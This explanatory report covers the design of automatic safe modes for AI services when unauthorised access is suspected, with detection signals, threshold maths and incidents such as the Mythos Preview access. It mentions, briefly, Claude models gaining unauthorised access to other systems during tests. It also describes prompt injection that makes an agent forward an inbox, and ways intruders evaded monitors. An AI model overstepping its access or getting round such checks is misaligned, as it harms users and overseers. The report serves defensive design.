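# Automatic safe modes for AI systems when unauthorised access is detected: design choices and trade-offs

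## What a safe mode is, and what counts as unauthorised access

A safe mode is a restricted state that a system's designers define in advance. The system enters it when a trigger fires and leaves it when set conditions hold. In an AI system, the trigger is one or more signals suggesting that someone is using the system without permission, together with a threshold for how strong the suspicion must be. The provider may then send requests to a weaker model, switch off the tools the model uses to act on other software, require a person to approve each step, or stop serving the account. The switch is fast because it is automatic, but it happens before anyone has checked whether the suspicion is right.

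A system in safe mode stays restricted until something releases it, whereas a model that refuses one request handles the next as usual. A permanent ban is not a safe mode because it has no release. An ordinary outage may look the same to the person locked out, but it is not a safe mode either, because nobody planned it or decided beforehand which functions would keep working. The difference between a refusal and a safe mode is sometimes slight. If a weaker model answers a single suspicious request, the restriction lasts only seconds, but it is still a very small safe mode because the designers chose in advance what the user would get instead of the normal answer.

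Unauthorised access is use of a system by someone with no right to use it, such as the holder of a stolen key. Prohibited use is use by an entitled person for a purpose the rules forbid. Unauthorised use means either of these. A false positive occurs when a trigger fires on legitimate use, and a false negative occurs when unauthorised use fires no trigger. Most of the public evidence on AI systems concerns classifiers, which are smaller automated models that score requests, outputs or behaviour. Most of these classifiers look for forbidden requests, so a good record is only weak evidence that they would catch an intruder.

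Every safe mode also depends on checks that can fail. A classifier may time out, or the service that verifies accounts may be unreachable, and someone must decide beforehand what happens to the waiting request. A system fails closed if it denies an action when the check on it cannot finish, as a cash machine does when it loses its connection to the bank and pays out nothing. It fails open if it allows the action, as when a power cut releases the electromagnets that lock some fire exits. Each choice suits its setting, because a bank can tolerate annoying a customer, and trapping people in a fire is worse than letting in a burglar. The common term "fail-safe" could describe either choice, because it doesn't specify whose safety is meant. The choice is harder for an AI provider because an attacker may break the check deliberately, to get in if the system fails open or to cut off every customer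 at once if it fails closed.

### Where the idea comes from

Spacecraft engineers have used safe modes for decades to avoid losing a craft to a fault. When the onboard software finds a fault it cannot resolve, it shuts down the instruments and other nonessential systems, keeps the solar panels facing the Sun, and waits for commands. The mission loses some days of science while controllers on the ground work out what went wrong and restore functions in stages.

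The same idea appears in general form in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) catalogue of safeguards. Its control CP-12, "Safe Mode", is a single sentence with two blanks, where the organisation fills in the conditions that trigger safe mode and the restrictions that then apply. NIST intends it for systems that support critical work, such as military operations, civilian space operations, nuclear power plants and air traffic control. The system can enter safe mode automatically or manually. A related control, SC-24, "Fail in Known State", has the organisation specify the state a system should enter when particular components fail, so that operators recognise the system's state after a failure.

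CP-12 has no blank for exit conditions. A designer has to turn to CP-10, on recovery, under which the organisation returns the system to a known state within a set time after a disruption, compromise or failure. NIST says this includes assessing the restored functions, restarting monitoring and, where required, reauthorising the system. Anyone adapting CP-12 to an AI product should probably write the exit conditions at the same time as the entry conditions.

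Elsewhere in the catalogue, NIST lists actions a contingency plan may include: orderly degradation, shutdown, fallback to manual operation, and modes used only when the organisation is under attack. It then asks organisations to consider whether keeping a service running during an incident conflicts with the ability to disable it automatically. The two usually conflict at least a little, and most design choices for an AI safe mode are ways of resolving that conflict. A related control, SI-17, covers fail-safe procedures. UpGuard's *SI-17* explains that the organisation pairs each failure it can anticipate with a response, because people who improvise during a failure tend to create new vulnerabilities.

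Choosing which functions to keep running in a safe mode is easier for older systems than for AI. *Fail-safe mode*, a glossary entry from the training company ORSYS, describes a hospital under attack that keeps its medical records readable but suspends online booking, a bank that suspects fraud and limits international transfers but still allows local withdrawals, and a smart home that responds to a security breach by turning off its cameras but leaving the smoke sensors on. In each case, the essential functions can be separated from those that an attacker would most want or that matter least for a day. A general-purpose model's abilities are harder to separate. For example, finding a flaw in a program to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

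Safe modes for AI systems differ from those on spacecraft in a second way. A probe in safe mode is responding to a fault and waits for its own controllers. An AI system may instead be responding to an intruder who studies the trigger and adapts to it, and the person asking to restore full service may be that intruder.

### Four cases that need different responses

Suppose a thief has a customer's API key, the secret string that a program sends with each request to show whose account it is using. If the provider misses the theft, the customer pays the bill and may lose private data, and other people suffer if the thief uses the model to cause harm. If the provider restricts the account by mistake, the customer's product stops working, interrupting its users' work. Even a correct restriction harms the owner, because the owner and the thief use the same key. The useful response is to replace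 the key and contact the owner through a channel the thief does not control.

When an entitled user does something forbidden, the provider has to judge the user's purpose. Asking them to log in again achieves nothing, because their identity is not in doubt. A wrong restriction hurts people whose honest work resembles the forbidden kind, such as a security tester looking for weaknesses in an employer's network or a biologist working on a dangerous pathogen. If the provider misses a real case, the harm falls on outsiders, such as the owner of the next network to be attacked, who have no relationship with the provider and no way to complain in advance. Providers have built much of their monitoring to detect this kind of misuse. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, reports on a system from the AI developer Anthropic that combines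 automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not keep what the customer sends, so a business that wants no records kept can still be monitored for misuse.

Agents, meaning models that act through tools such as a browser or an email account, can be misused even when everyone with a login behaves well. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise their email, and one message might contain text telling the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The stranger has no account but is briefly, in effect, using the system with the user's permissions. A missed attack hurts the user and anyone whose data the agent can reach, while a false alarm mostly hurts the user, whose task stops, perhaps half done. Because both harms fall largely on one innocent person who is often at the keyboard, it makes sense to ask that person for approval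 before the agent sends anything, rather than suspend their account and punish the victim. Asking for approval wouldn't stop a thief with a stolen key, who would simply approve the request.

An intruder in the servers that hold the model is the most serious of the four cases, and a safe mode that restricts the model's behaviour is least effective against it. The intruder may want to copy the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A copy will run on other machines, where none of the provider's triggers exist. An intruder with enough control of the servers could also switch the safe mode off, so the trigger and the power to act on it need to be somewhere the intruder has not reached. A missed intrusion harms the provider and potentially anyone a stolen model could be used against, and later restrictions can't undo that harm. A false alarm that takes the servers offline harms every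 customer at once.

The nearest public example dates from October 2026, when Cathedral, a security start-up, ran AI agents against Anthropic under the company's bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents found paths into Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems in that time. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Washington Post, gives Anthropic's side. By that account, Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and the company cut off access the same day. It also disabled the outside software involved until the supplier confirmed a fix. This resembles a safe mode with an exit condition, though the report does not indicate that the step was automatic. Anthropic said that Cathedral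 had reached neither the model weights nor customers' conversations with the models, and accused it of overstating the findings and not fully following the scheme's rules. The case is evidence about monitoring in ordinary business software, and does not show whether the same monitoring would notice a patient intruder closer to the model.

In all four cases, a person misuses the AI system or the machines it runs on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines the reverse, four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Containing a model is a separate problem that requires different mechanisms.

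### The Mythos Preview incident

The best-documented case of unauthorised access to a restricted model involved Claude Mythos Preview, and no trigger is known to have caught it. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under Project Glasswing, about a dozen named partners and some 40 other organisations could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

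Two weeks later, on 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. They got in through an outside contractor's environment, where one of them had legitimate access for other work. The story came to light because someone talked. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Bloomberg relied on documents and a person who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal, and the group supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The access lasted at least two weeks. On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeated Bloomberg's report that the group still had access, and the date on which it ended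 is not public.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report "claiming unauthorized access" through one of its third-party vendor environments. A spokesperson said the company had no indication that the activity extended beyond the vendor or affected its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). Anthropic gave the news agency AFP the same account of the investigation, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* adds that a small number of outside vendors help the company with model development. The size of the group, the date it got in and what it did with the model all come from Bloomberg's reporting, as does the claim, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, that the group could reach many other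 unreleased Anthropic models. The demonstration makes the access hard to doubt, but the source's assurance that the group only wanted to play with new models deserves more caution, because a person who fears reprisal has good reason to give it. On 22 April, Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing and the full scope as unclear, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a result since.

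If no automatic safeguard was triggered, the credentials may be part of the reason. A login check establishes that the password or key is correct and that the account has some permission to use the system. Bloomberg's source had permission to use Anthropic models through contract work evaluating them, so by that account the group didn't need a stolen login. To an automated check, the group's sessions could well have looked like those of a vetted worker at an approved supplier. David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access to the model. When only a handful of users among thousands are unauthorised, false alarms can easily outnumber correct detections.

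Slashdot quotes Bloomberg as reporting that, according to its source, the group's members tried to avoid detection by running no prompts related to cybersecurity and instead trying tasks like building simple websites. The authorised users were there to hunt for software vulnerabilities, and the browser maker Mozilla used the preview to identify and patch 271 of them in Firefox. If the only trigger had been a classifier that looks for forbidden requests, it would have flagged Mozilla and missed the forum group.

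A trigger also has to cover the route an intruder uses. Techopedia's *Anthropic's Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* reports that people familiar with the matter linked the activity to an external development platform, not to the production API that ordinary customers use to reach Anthropic's models. The Next Web places the weakness in the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and those of a vendor that held credentials. Anthropic did not say in April how closely it monitored that environment. The episode may have been a false negative in the strict sense, where a detector covered the route but did not flag the activity, or there may have been no detector on that route. A false negative would call for better signals, while a missing detector would call for wider coverage.

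## Choosing the signals that trigger it

A stolen key, an authorised user with a forbidden purpose, a hijacked agent and an intruder in the servers leave different traces, and no single signal detects all four. A designer who starts from the detector already installed will probably watch for one case and assume the others look similar. It is safer to ask what each signal detects, how soon it arrives and which innocent behaviour would also trigger it.

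### Leaked keys and passwords

The clearest sign that a key is in danger is that it has appeared in public. GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, scans public code for strings that look like keys and sends each match to the company that issued the key. When OpenAI joined the scheme, GitHub (2021) said the whole process, from scan to disabled key, took a few seconds. Anthropic's *API Key Best Practices* describes the same arrangement for Claude keys, with an email to the owner. OpenAI also disables keys that it finds elsewhere on the public internet or in apps distributed through an app store.

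Leaked passwords take longer to detect. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, a service that scores the risk of logins to company accounts, searches criminal forums and breach dumps for passwords and checks them against the customer's current records. It raises an alert only if a leaked password still works, so people who changed theirs after an old breach aren't flagged. The check runs after login, and Microsoft says results from such checks can take up to 48 hours to appear. That may be far too late. *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* (Nuth, 2026), written for the security vendor Tenable, describes an attacker who went from leaked cloud credentials to full administrator access in under ten minutes.

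A key found in public code is exposed, whether or not anyone has used it. A safe mode triggered by such a leak can therefore start before anyone misuses the key, but it may also stop the owner's product when nobody else ever saw the key. Few would call this a false positive, since the owner has to replace an exposed key anyway. The larger weakness is that the trigger misses stolen keys that never appear in public code, such as one copied from a laptop.

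### Unfamiliar places, devices and networks

Entra compares each login with the user's past addresses, locations, devices and browsers. It can flag an unfamiliar combination during login, in time to require a second proof of identity. A separate offline check looks for two logins from places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time available. Both checks can catch the use of a stolen password, but they can also flag users who have a new laptop, are on a business trip or use a VPN that routes their traffic through another country. The travel check is designed to discount VPNs and locations that colleagues use regularly.

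Checks that compare a login with a user's past behaviour need a record of that behaviour. Microsoft Entra switches off its unfamiliar-login check for new users for at least five days, and a user can return to this learning period after a long absence. Its travel check has a learning period of 14 days or ten logins, whichever comes first. Someone who takes over a new or dormant account may therefore face weaker checks. An attacker can also skip the login by stealing a session token, the data that keeps a user logged in. Entra flags tokens that appear in unexpected places, but Microsoft warns that at low and medium risk levels this detection produces more false positives than most other detections.

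An address allowlist is simpler and needs no history. The customer lists the network addresses from which its programs call the model, and the provider rejects requests from any other address. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* explains that a valid key used from an unlisted address gets an error. Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* describes a similar check on every authenticated request from enterprise customers. An allowlist refuses requests one at a time, so it is not itself a safe mode, but a refusal can be used as a signal to trigger one. If a valid key is used repeatedly from an unlisted address, either the customer has moved its servers or somebody else has the key.

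Customers' networks sometimes change without the developers noticing. OpenAI advises customers with blocked requests to check whether a VPN, firewall, proxy or cloud provider has changed their outgoing address. In the forum thread *Realtime /v1/realtime/calls suddenly failing with 401 ip_not_authorized*, however, a developer reports that OpenAI's service began refusing live calls from an address on the allowlist, and the reply says the cause is still unconfirmed.

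An address also reveals little about who is using it. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* makes this point about traffic in the other direction, from OpenAI's products to customers' servers, where an allowlist identifies OpenAI's network but the customer must still authenticate the user. Similarly, an intruder working inside an approved supplier's network passes an address check, as does an agent that an outsider has hijacked on its owner's computer.

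### Changes in volume and pattern

Thieves who resell access or run large jobs change how an account behaves. *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes two detectors that look for such changes. One learns which models each identity normally calls, from which addresses and with which client software, and reports large departures. The other learns the usual number of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and reports a jump only when other unusual signs accompany it. A request for a higher usage quota can be another clue, since AWS's *Resource Hijacking* reports that some attackers make one.

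AWS gives both detectors' findings a default severity of low, which seems right because legitimate use can produce the same signals. A product launch raises volume, growing customers ask for higher quotas, and every customer who upgrades to a newly released model calls a model their account has never called before.

Volume per account is also a poor guide when an attacker has many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to train their own models on the answers. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy developer might also reach. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

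Comparing activity across accounts worked better. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*, the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use, and Anthropic traced the campaigns partly by matching addresses and request metadata. This is some of the better public evidence about unauthorised access, because the accounts were fraudulent and broke Anthropic's regional restrictions. But innocent users can also set off a trigger based on links between accounts, for example when many people at a university or large office share a network and ask similar questions.

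Learned baselines are also less reliable when a product is new, because they may treat intruders' activity as normal. Any baseline for the route used by the Mythos Preview group, for example, would have included the intruders from the first day.

### Content classifiers

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for the Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 models, describes classifiers that check every request for risky cybersecurity work and attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. On Opus 5.5, they also check for some biology and some work on building advanced language models. They act while the request is being processed, sometimes before the model produces any output. The cybersecurity classifiers may flag a request to write an exploit or test a network's defences, but users can still ask the model to scan source code for vulnerabilities.

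A classifier of this kind infers intent from subject matter. That is a reasonable way to look for prohibited use, although a hired security tester and a criminal may type the same request. It is a poor way to identify a person, because the same words would look equally suspicious from the account's owner and from a thief. A thief who sticks to harmless tasks, as the Mythos Preview group reportedly did, produces nothing suspicious for the classifier to detect. A flag is not conclusive evidence of prohibited use either. OpenAI tells users that a safety notice does not by itself mean they have broken its rules.

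The content of requests can be evidence of who is using an account when a designer compares it with the account's past requests. Suppose a payroll company's key has been used for tax questions for a year and is then used to request exploits. The abrupt change suggests a new user, which the request alone would not. The company may have hired a security engineer, so the change is a reason to check who is using the key.

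Anthropic's classifiers also review everything the model reads, including memory, files, web search results and material from connected services. Otherwise, a user could hide a forbidden request in an attachment, and instructions planted in a web page would escape review. The drawback is that users can trigger the safeguard with words they did not write. An analyst who asks for a summary of a report on malicious software might trigger it because the report contains terms an attacker would use. An outsider could also trigger it deliberately by emailing suspicious text to a company whose assistant reads the inbox.

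Flagged text can also persist. Anthropic warns that a user who switches back to the stronger model may trigger the safeguard again if the original request is still in the conversation. A passage in memory or in a shared file could presumably do the same in later conversations. Designers should therefore record where flagged text came from and not count search results or incoming email against the user. Uploaded files are harder to handle, because counting them penalises the analyst and ignoring them reopens the loophole.

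### Signs that an agent is following someone else's text

Prompt injection is text that makes a model abandon its instructions and follow an attacker's. The attacker can type the text into the prompt (direct injection) or put it in an email, web page or document that the agent reads (indirect injection). A detector may cover only one kind. For example, AWS offers a finding for direct injection, based on a filter detecting an attack with high confidence, but it does not cover indirect injection.

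Behaviour is often a better clue than wording, because an injected agent eventually has to act. If the user asked for a summary and the agent tries to forward the inbox, the action does not follow from the task. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to compare each proposed tool call with the approved scope before it runs, pause ambiguous or high-risk calls for human approval, and fail closed if the review is unavailable. A check at this point can stop the agent from forwarding the inbox.

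Microsoft's detectors for agents flag access to unfamiliar resources, spikes in sign-ins, failed attempts to reach forbidden resources, and sign-ins on behalf of a user whose account already looks risky. Microsoft currently runs all of them offline, so they can help an investigator find a compromised agent but may come too late to protect the inbox.

Users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions it reads. A developer may tell it to follow the installation steps in a manual, and those steps may include downloading software from a site the agent has never visited. The trigger therefore needs both the user's original request and the agent's action as inputs, but a vague request such as "deal with my email" can still be interpreted in many ways.

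### Failed integrity checks

The signals so far rely on the machines running the model being sound, and integrity checks test whether they are. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026) examines these checks for devices that run models locally, such as drones and heart monitors. In remote attestation, a device proves to another computer that its software is in an approved state before receiving the model or its decryption key. A failed check can keep the model off a compromised machine.

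Attestation checks a device at a single moment, so finding the correct model in storage does not prove that the device used that model for a later answer. Operators can also send canary inputs, which are test questions with known answers, and flag devices that get them wrong. Oesch and colleagues point out that a compromised device may recognise the canaries and answer those correctly.

A failed integrity check is also ambiguous, because a machine may have installed a legitimate update before the operator added it to the approved list. One defence in the paper rearranges a model's internal numbers without changing its answers, and a simple check would fail each time. Attackers may also want a check to fail. If a failure shuts down a heart monitor, for example, they can trigger one to switch the monitor off. The same reasoning applies to a provider's servers, where an integrity failure is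 one of the few signals meant to detect an intruder in the machines, but the paper's evidence concerns devices that an attacker can physically capture.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) goes further by proposing to reduce an agent's authority whenever the evidence for trusting it lapses, even if its credentials are unchanged. A new model version or a failed security control could trigger the reduction. Shajari tested the design only on simulated trading. Because many such changes involve no misuse, an operator who adopts the idea should keep these triggers separate from those for unauthorised use, so that nobody treats a software update as a break-in.

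### One decisive event or a running score

Some events justify a restriction on their own. Microsoft always rates a leaked working password or a login from an address it has tied to a known attacker as high risk, because it regards both as proof. A rule from the security company Elastic, *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action* (2026), fires when someone uses a key meant for calling AI models to delete safeguards or turn off logging. It fires even if AWS blocks the attempt, since few legitimate programs would try.

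Most signals are weaker, and a system can add them up over time. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, a single request may trigger an additional safety check. If an account accumulates enough risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, the checks temporarily apply to everything it sends to certain models, and new risky activity extends that period. A running score can catch someone who divides a forbidden project into harmless-looking pieces. It also most affects people who do legitimate security work all day, and it can be slow to flag an attacker who spreads the pieces over several accounts. If a thief and the owner use the same key, the score combines their activity.

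Detectors also differ in whether a person writes the pattern or software learns it. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026) is a fixed rule for detecting the use of stolen cloud credentials to run AI models, a threat that AWS addresses with learned baselines. The rule fires when a long-lived key requests the list of available models and then calls one within 15 minutes. A thief has to find out which models the key can reach, whereas an established product is already set up to use a particular model and normally runs on short-lived credentials. Elastic rates a match as high severity and names one likely false positive, a developer trying the service for the first time.

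A fixed rule works from the first day, and a reviewer can see exactly why it fired. An attacker can see this too, and might evade the rule by waiting 16 minutes or by guessing a model's name instead of listing the models. A learned detector may notice a method that nobody anticipated, but it needs a history of activity to learn from and can mistake any change for a threat. Incorrect feedback can also make it miss attacks. In Microsoft's report on risky agents, marking an alert "confirm safe" tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity, so an administrator who does this by mistake could hide an intruder's next visit.

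Anomalies are therefore more useful as one input to a decision than as the sole basis for it. For example, Elastic's *Entra ID Protection* rule collects Microsoft's login alerts for comparison with other activity, and Elastic warns against using them as a standalone detection.

### Adjusting a trigger for trusted accounts

A provider can require stronger evidence before it restricts an account it has reason to trust. Anthropic says it is factoring "a range of account trust signals" into its safeguards to block fewer legitimate requests, but it does not list them. They could plausibly include a verified identity, a long payment history and earlier alerts that turned out to be mistaken. Entra similarly assigns a lower risk to logins from locations that the customer has marked as trusted.

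An account's good history is much more useful for judging possible prohibited use than for detecting stolen keys. A hospital laboratory's record is a reason to interpret its questions about viruses charitably, but a thief with the laboratory's key inherits that record, and highly trusted accounts are the most worth stealing. A designer can therefore make the content classifier more lenient for accounts with a good history without relaxing the checks on device, network and leaked keys. Trusted categories also attract impostors. The Hacker News reports that, after the distillation campaigns, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups.

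### Matching signals to cases

The ratings in this table are judgements about a typical deployment, and a particular product may differ.

| Signal | Stolen key or login | Prohibited use | Hijacked agent | Intruder in the servers | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked key or password | Strong | None | None | Weak | Seconds for keys in public code, up to two days for passwords |
| Unfamiliar place or device | Moderate | None | None | Weak | During login |
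| Address outside the allowlist | Strong | None | None | Weak | On the first request |
| Change in volume or pattern | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Weak | After enough use to stand out |
| Content classifier | Weak | Strong | Moderate | None | During the request |
| Agent action outside the task | Weak | Weak | Strong | None | Before the action, if the system checks each tool call |
| Failed integrity check | None | None | None | Moderate | At the next check |

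### A worked trigger for a company assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads email and files and can share them with outsiders. Employees sign in with their company login. The company wants a trigger that detects when someone else is using an employee's account. Elastic's rules are a useful model because they state their inputs, time window and known false positives, but the company also needs to name someone responsible for the trigger.

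| Element | Definition |
|---|---|
| Decisive inputs | The login service finds the employee's working password in a leak, or the employee rejects an unexpected login prompt and reports it |
| Contributing inputs | A: a login from a device and a network that are both new for this employee. B: the assistant opens far more sensitive files than this employee normally uses. C: the assistant receives a request to share files or forward mail outside the company |
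| Time window | 30 minutes after A, across all of the employee's sessions |
| Fires when | Either decisive input arrives, or B or C follows A within the window |
| Inputs left out | Content-classifier flags, which feed a separate trigger for prohibited use |
| Exceptions | A does not count for a replacement device that the IT department has registered. Each exception expires after seven days and never cancels a decisive input |
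| Missing data | If the login service is unavailable, outside sharing waits for a colleague's approval and other functions continue |
| Owner | The head of identity security, with a named deputy, who reviews every firing within one working day |

The 30-minute window is a starting guess, which the owner should adjust using the company's own logs. If an employee logs in from an airport on a new laptop and reads some email, only A is set off and the assistant does not enter safe mode. It does enter safe mode if a thief logs in from an unknown machine and shares a client folder 12 minutes later, because that sets off both A and C.

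A trigger that requires a login from an unfamiliar device, followed soon by an outgoing file, will miss a thief who reads a few files a day and sends nothing. It will also miss an AI assistant hijacked through a malicious email, because the employee is on their usual device, so the company needs a second trigger that compares the assistant's actions with the employee's request. The first trigger will sometimes fire on an honest consultant who borrows a laptop at a client's office and promptly sends the client a file.

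## Setting the threshold

A designer who sets the threshold must trade off missing intruders against restricting legitimate users. A better detector eases this trade-off, but it matters at least as much how rare unauthorised use is and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### Why most flags are false

A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false flags when unauthorised sessions are rare. Suppose a hypothetical service has 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 100 are unauthorised. Its detector catches 95% of the unauthorised sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the 999,900 legitimate ones. The provider then gets 95 correct flags a day and about 5,000 false ones, so the detector's precision (the share of flagged sessions that are unauthorised) is about 1.9%.

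Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Let b be the base rate, which is the share of all sessions that are unauthorised. Let s be the share of unauthorised sessions that the detector catches, and f the share of legitimate sessions that it wrongly flags. Correct flags then make up a share bs of all sessions and false flags a share (1 − b)f, so:

precision = bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)

When b is very small, precision depends mostly on f. If the detector in the example caught every unauthorised session, precision would rise only to 2.0%. If it made half as many false flags instead, precision would nearly double, to 3.7%. For half of the flags to be correct, f would have to fall to about one in 10,000, roughly the base rate.

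Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this argument to computer break-ins. In the paper's example, a small office network produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from intruders. For two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about one record in 100,000. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be genuine. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector's usefulness depends less on recognising intrusions than on suppressing false alarms. Several detectors that researchers had tested by then raised false alarms at 10 to 1,000 times the tolerable rate, though the best came close to it. Erbacher, in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), found that the argument still holds and that the field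 still lacks a clear idea of how low the false-alarm rate has to be.

Axelsson worried mainly about the person who answers the alarms. Studies of power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most operators would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false, although nobody had run such experiments on computer security staff. An automatic safe mode removes that person and restricts all 5,095 flagged sessions, so users are restricted by false alarms that a weary operator would have ignored.

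A false-positive rate also means little unless its unit is stated. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of requests and a typical session contains 40 requests, it will flag about 2% of legitimate sessions, assuming its errors are independent. A longer unit can help the defender. Axelsson noted that someone using a stolen identity may leave traces in many more records than a quick network attack does, so a detector that judges a week of activity has more evidence than one that judges a single login.

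Nobody knows the base rate exactly, because undetected intruders aren't counted. In the example, precision would be 16% with 1,000 unauthorised sessions instead of 100, and 0.2% with ten. Investigating a random sample of sessions can give an unbiased estimate of the base rate, but it takes a lot of work, since at the example's original rate a sample of 10,000 would contain one intruder on average.

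### Adding a second check

A provider can raise precision by checking flagged sessions again before it restricts anyone. If the second check confirms 90% of the correct flags and 2% of the false ones, about 86 correct flags and 100 false ones remain, so precision rises to about 46%. But the provider then misses nine or ten more intruders a day, because the two checks together catch 85.5% of unauthorised sessions instead of 95%.

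The calculation is simplest in odds. Before any check, the odds that a session is unauthorised are 1 to 9,999. A flag from the detector multiplies these odds by s/f, here 190, and confirmation by the second check multiplies them by 0.90/0.02, or 45. The odds are therefore about 0.019 to 1 after the flag, a probability of 1.9%, and 0.86 to 1 after the confirmation, a probability of 46%.

The designer has to measure that 2% on sessions the detector has already wrongly flagged, because these sessions are harder to judge than ordinary traffic. If the detector flags people for logging in from a new country and the second check also treats foreign addresses as suspicious, the same travellers will fail both. If the second check confirmed 40% of the false flags instead of 2%, precision would be about 4%. A useful second check therefore uses different evidence, such as a second proof of identity or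 a call to the account's owner. Staff can also review flags, but at three minutes each, 5,095 flags would take about 255 hours of work a day.

Anthropic uses two automated stages in the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These classifiers detect prohibited use rather than intruders, but the design would work for either. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which a classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a more accurate one. The first classifier can flag that many because a flag only triggers a second check, whereas refusing 10% of all traffic would be intolerable.

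In the final version, a probe of the model's internal activity screens exchanges first, using even less computation. The full system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier classifiers, and Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to computation. Even at that low flag rate, at least 98% of flags would be false if fewer than one exchange in 100,000 were forbidden.

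*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a variant with two thresholds for Google's models. The probe decides the cases above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and only the uncertain cases in between go to a more expensive language model. For a safe mode, the upper threshold suits decisive evidence, such as a leaked password that still works, because a second check would only cause delay.

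### How much suspicion justifies a restriction

Even at a precision of 46%, more than half of the restricted users are innocent. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the restriction does to them and how much harm it prevents.

Let p be the probability that a session is unauthorised, given all the evidence so far. Let L be the harm that an unauthorised session does if nobody intervenes, e the share of that harm a response averts, and c the cost of the response to a legitimate user. Restricting the session averts an expected harm of peL and imposes an expected cost of (1 − p)c. The provider should act when peL is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to:

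p > c / (c + eL)

For example, suppose an intruder would cause $10,000 of harm (L). Falling back to a weaker model averts 60% of that harm but costs a legitimate user $5 in worse answers. Suspending the account averts 95% but costs a legitimate user $500. Fallback is then better than doing nothing when the probability of an intrusion (p) exceeds about 0.08%, and suspension is better than doing nothing when p exceeds 5%.

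Compared with fallback, suspension averts another 35% of the harm, worth $3,500, at an extra cost of $495, so it is the better choice only when p exceeds 495/(495 + 3,500), or about 12%. When p is between 5% and 12%, suspension is better than doing nothing but worse than fallback.

In the service with a million sessions, p is about 1.9% after the detector's flag, which is high enough to justify fallback but not suspension. After the second check, p is about 46%, and suspension becomes the better response. The table shows what each policy would achieve in a day, not counting any drawbacks of running the second check.

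| Policy | Harm averted | Cost to legitimate users | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback for every flag | $570,000 | $25,000 | $545,000 |
| Suspension for every flag | $903,000 | $2,500,000 | −$1,597,000 |
| Suspension after the second check, nothing before it | $812,000 | $50,000 | $762,000 |
| Fallback for every flag, then suspension after the second check | $869,000 | $74,000 | $795,000 |

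The graded policy does best. It can start the mildest response early, on weak evidence, because a mistake at that level does little harm. A more severe response requires more evidence.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general threshold for decisions of this kind. Under this threshold, it can be rational to act against someone who is probably innocent, as when a bank declines a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A designer might count the $9,500 that suspension saves as a benefit of acting and the full $10,000 loss as a cost of not acting. This would count most of the money twice and halve the suspension threshold to about 2.5%.

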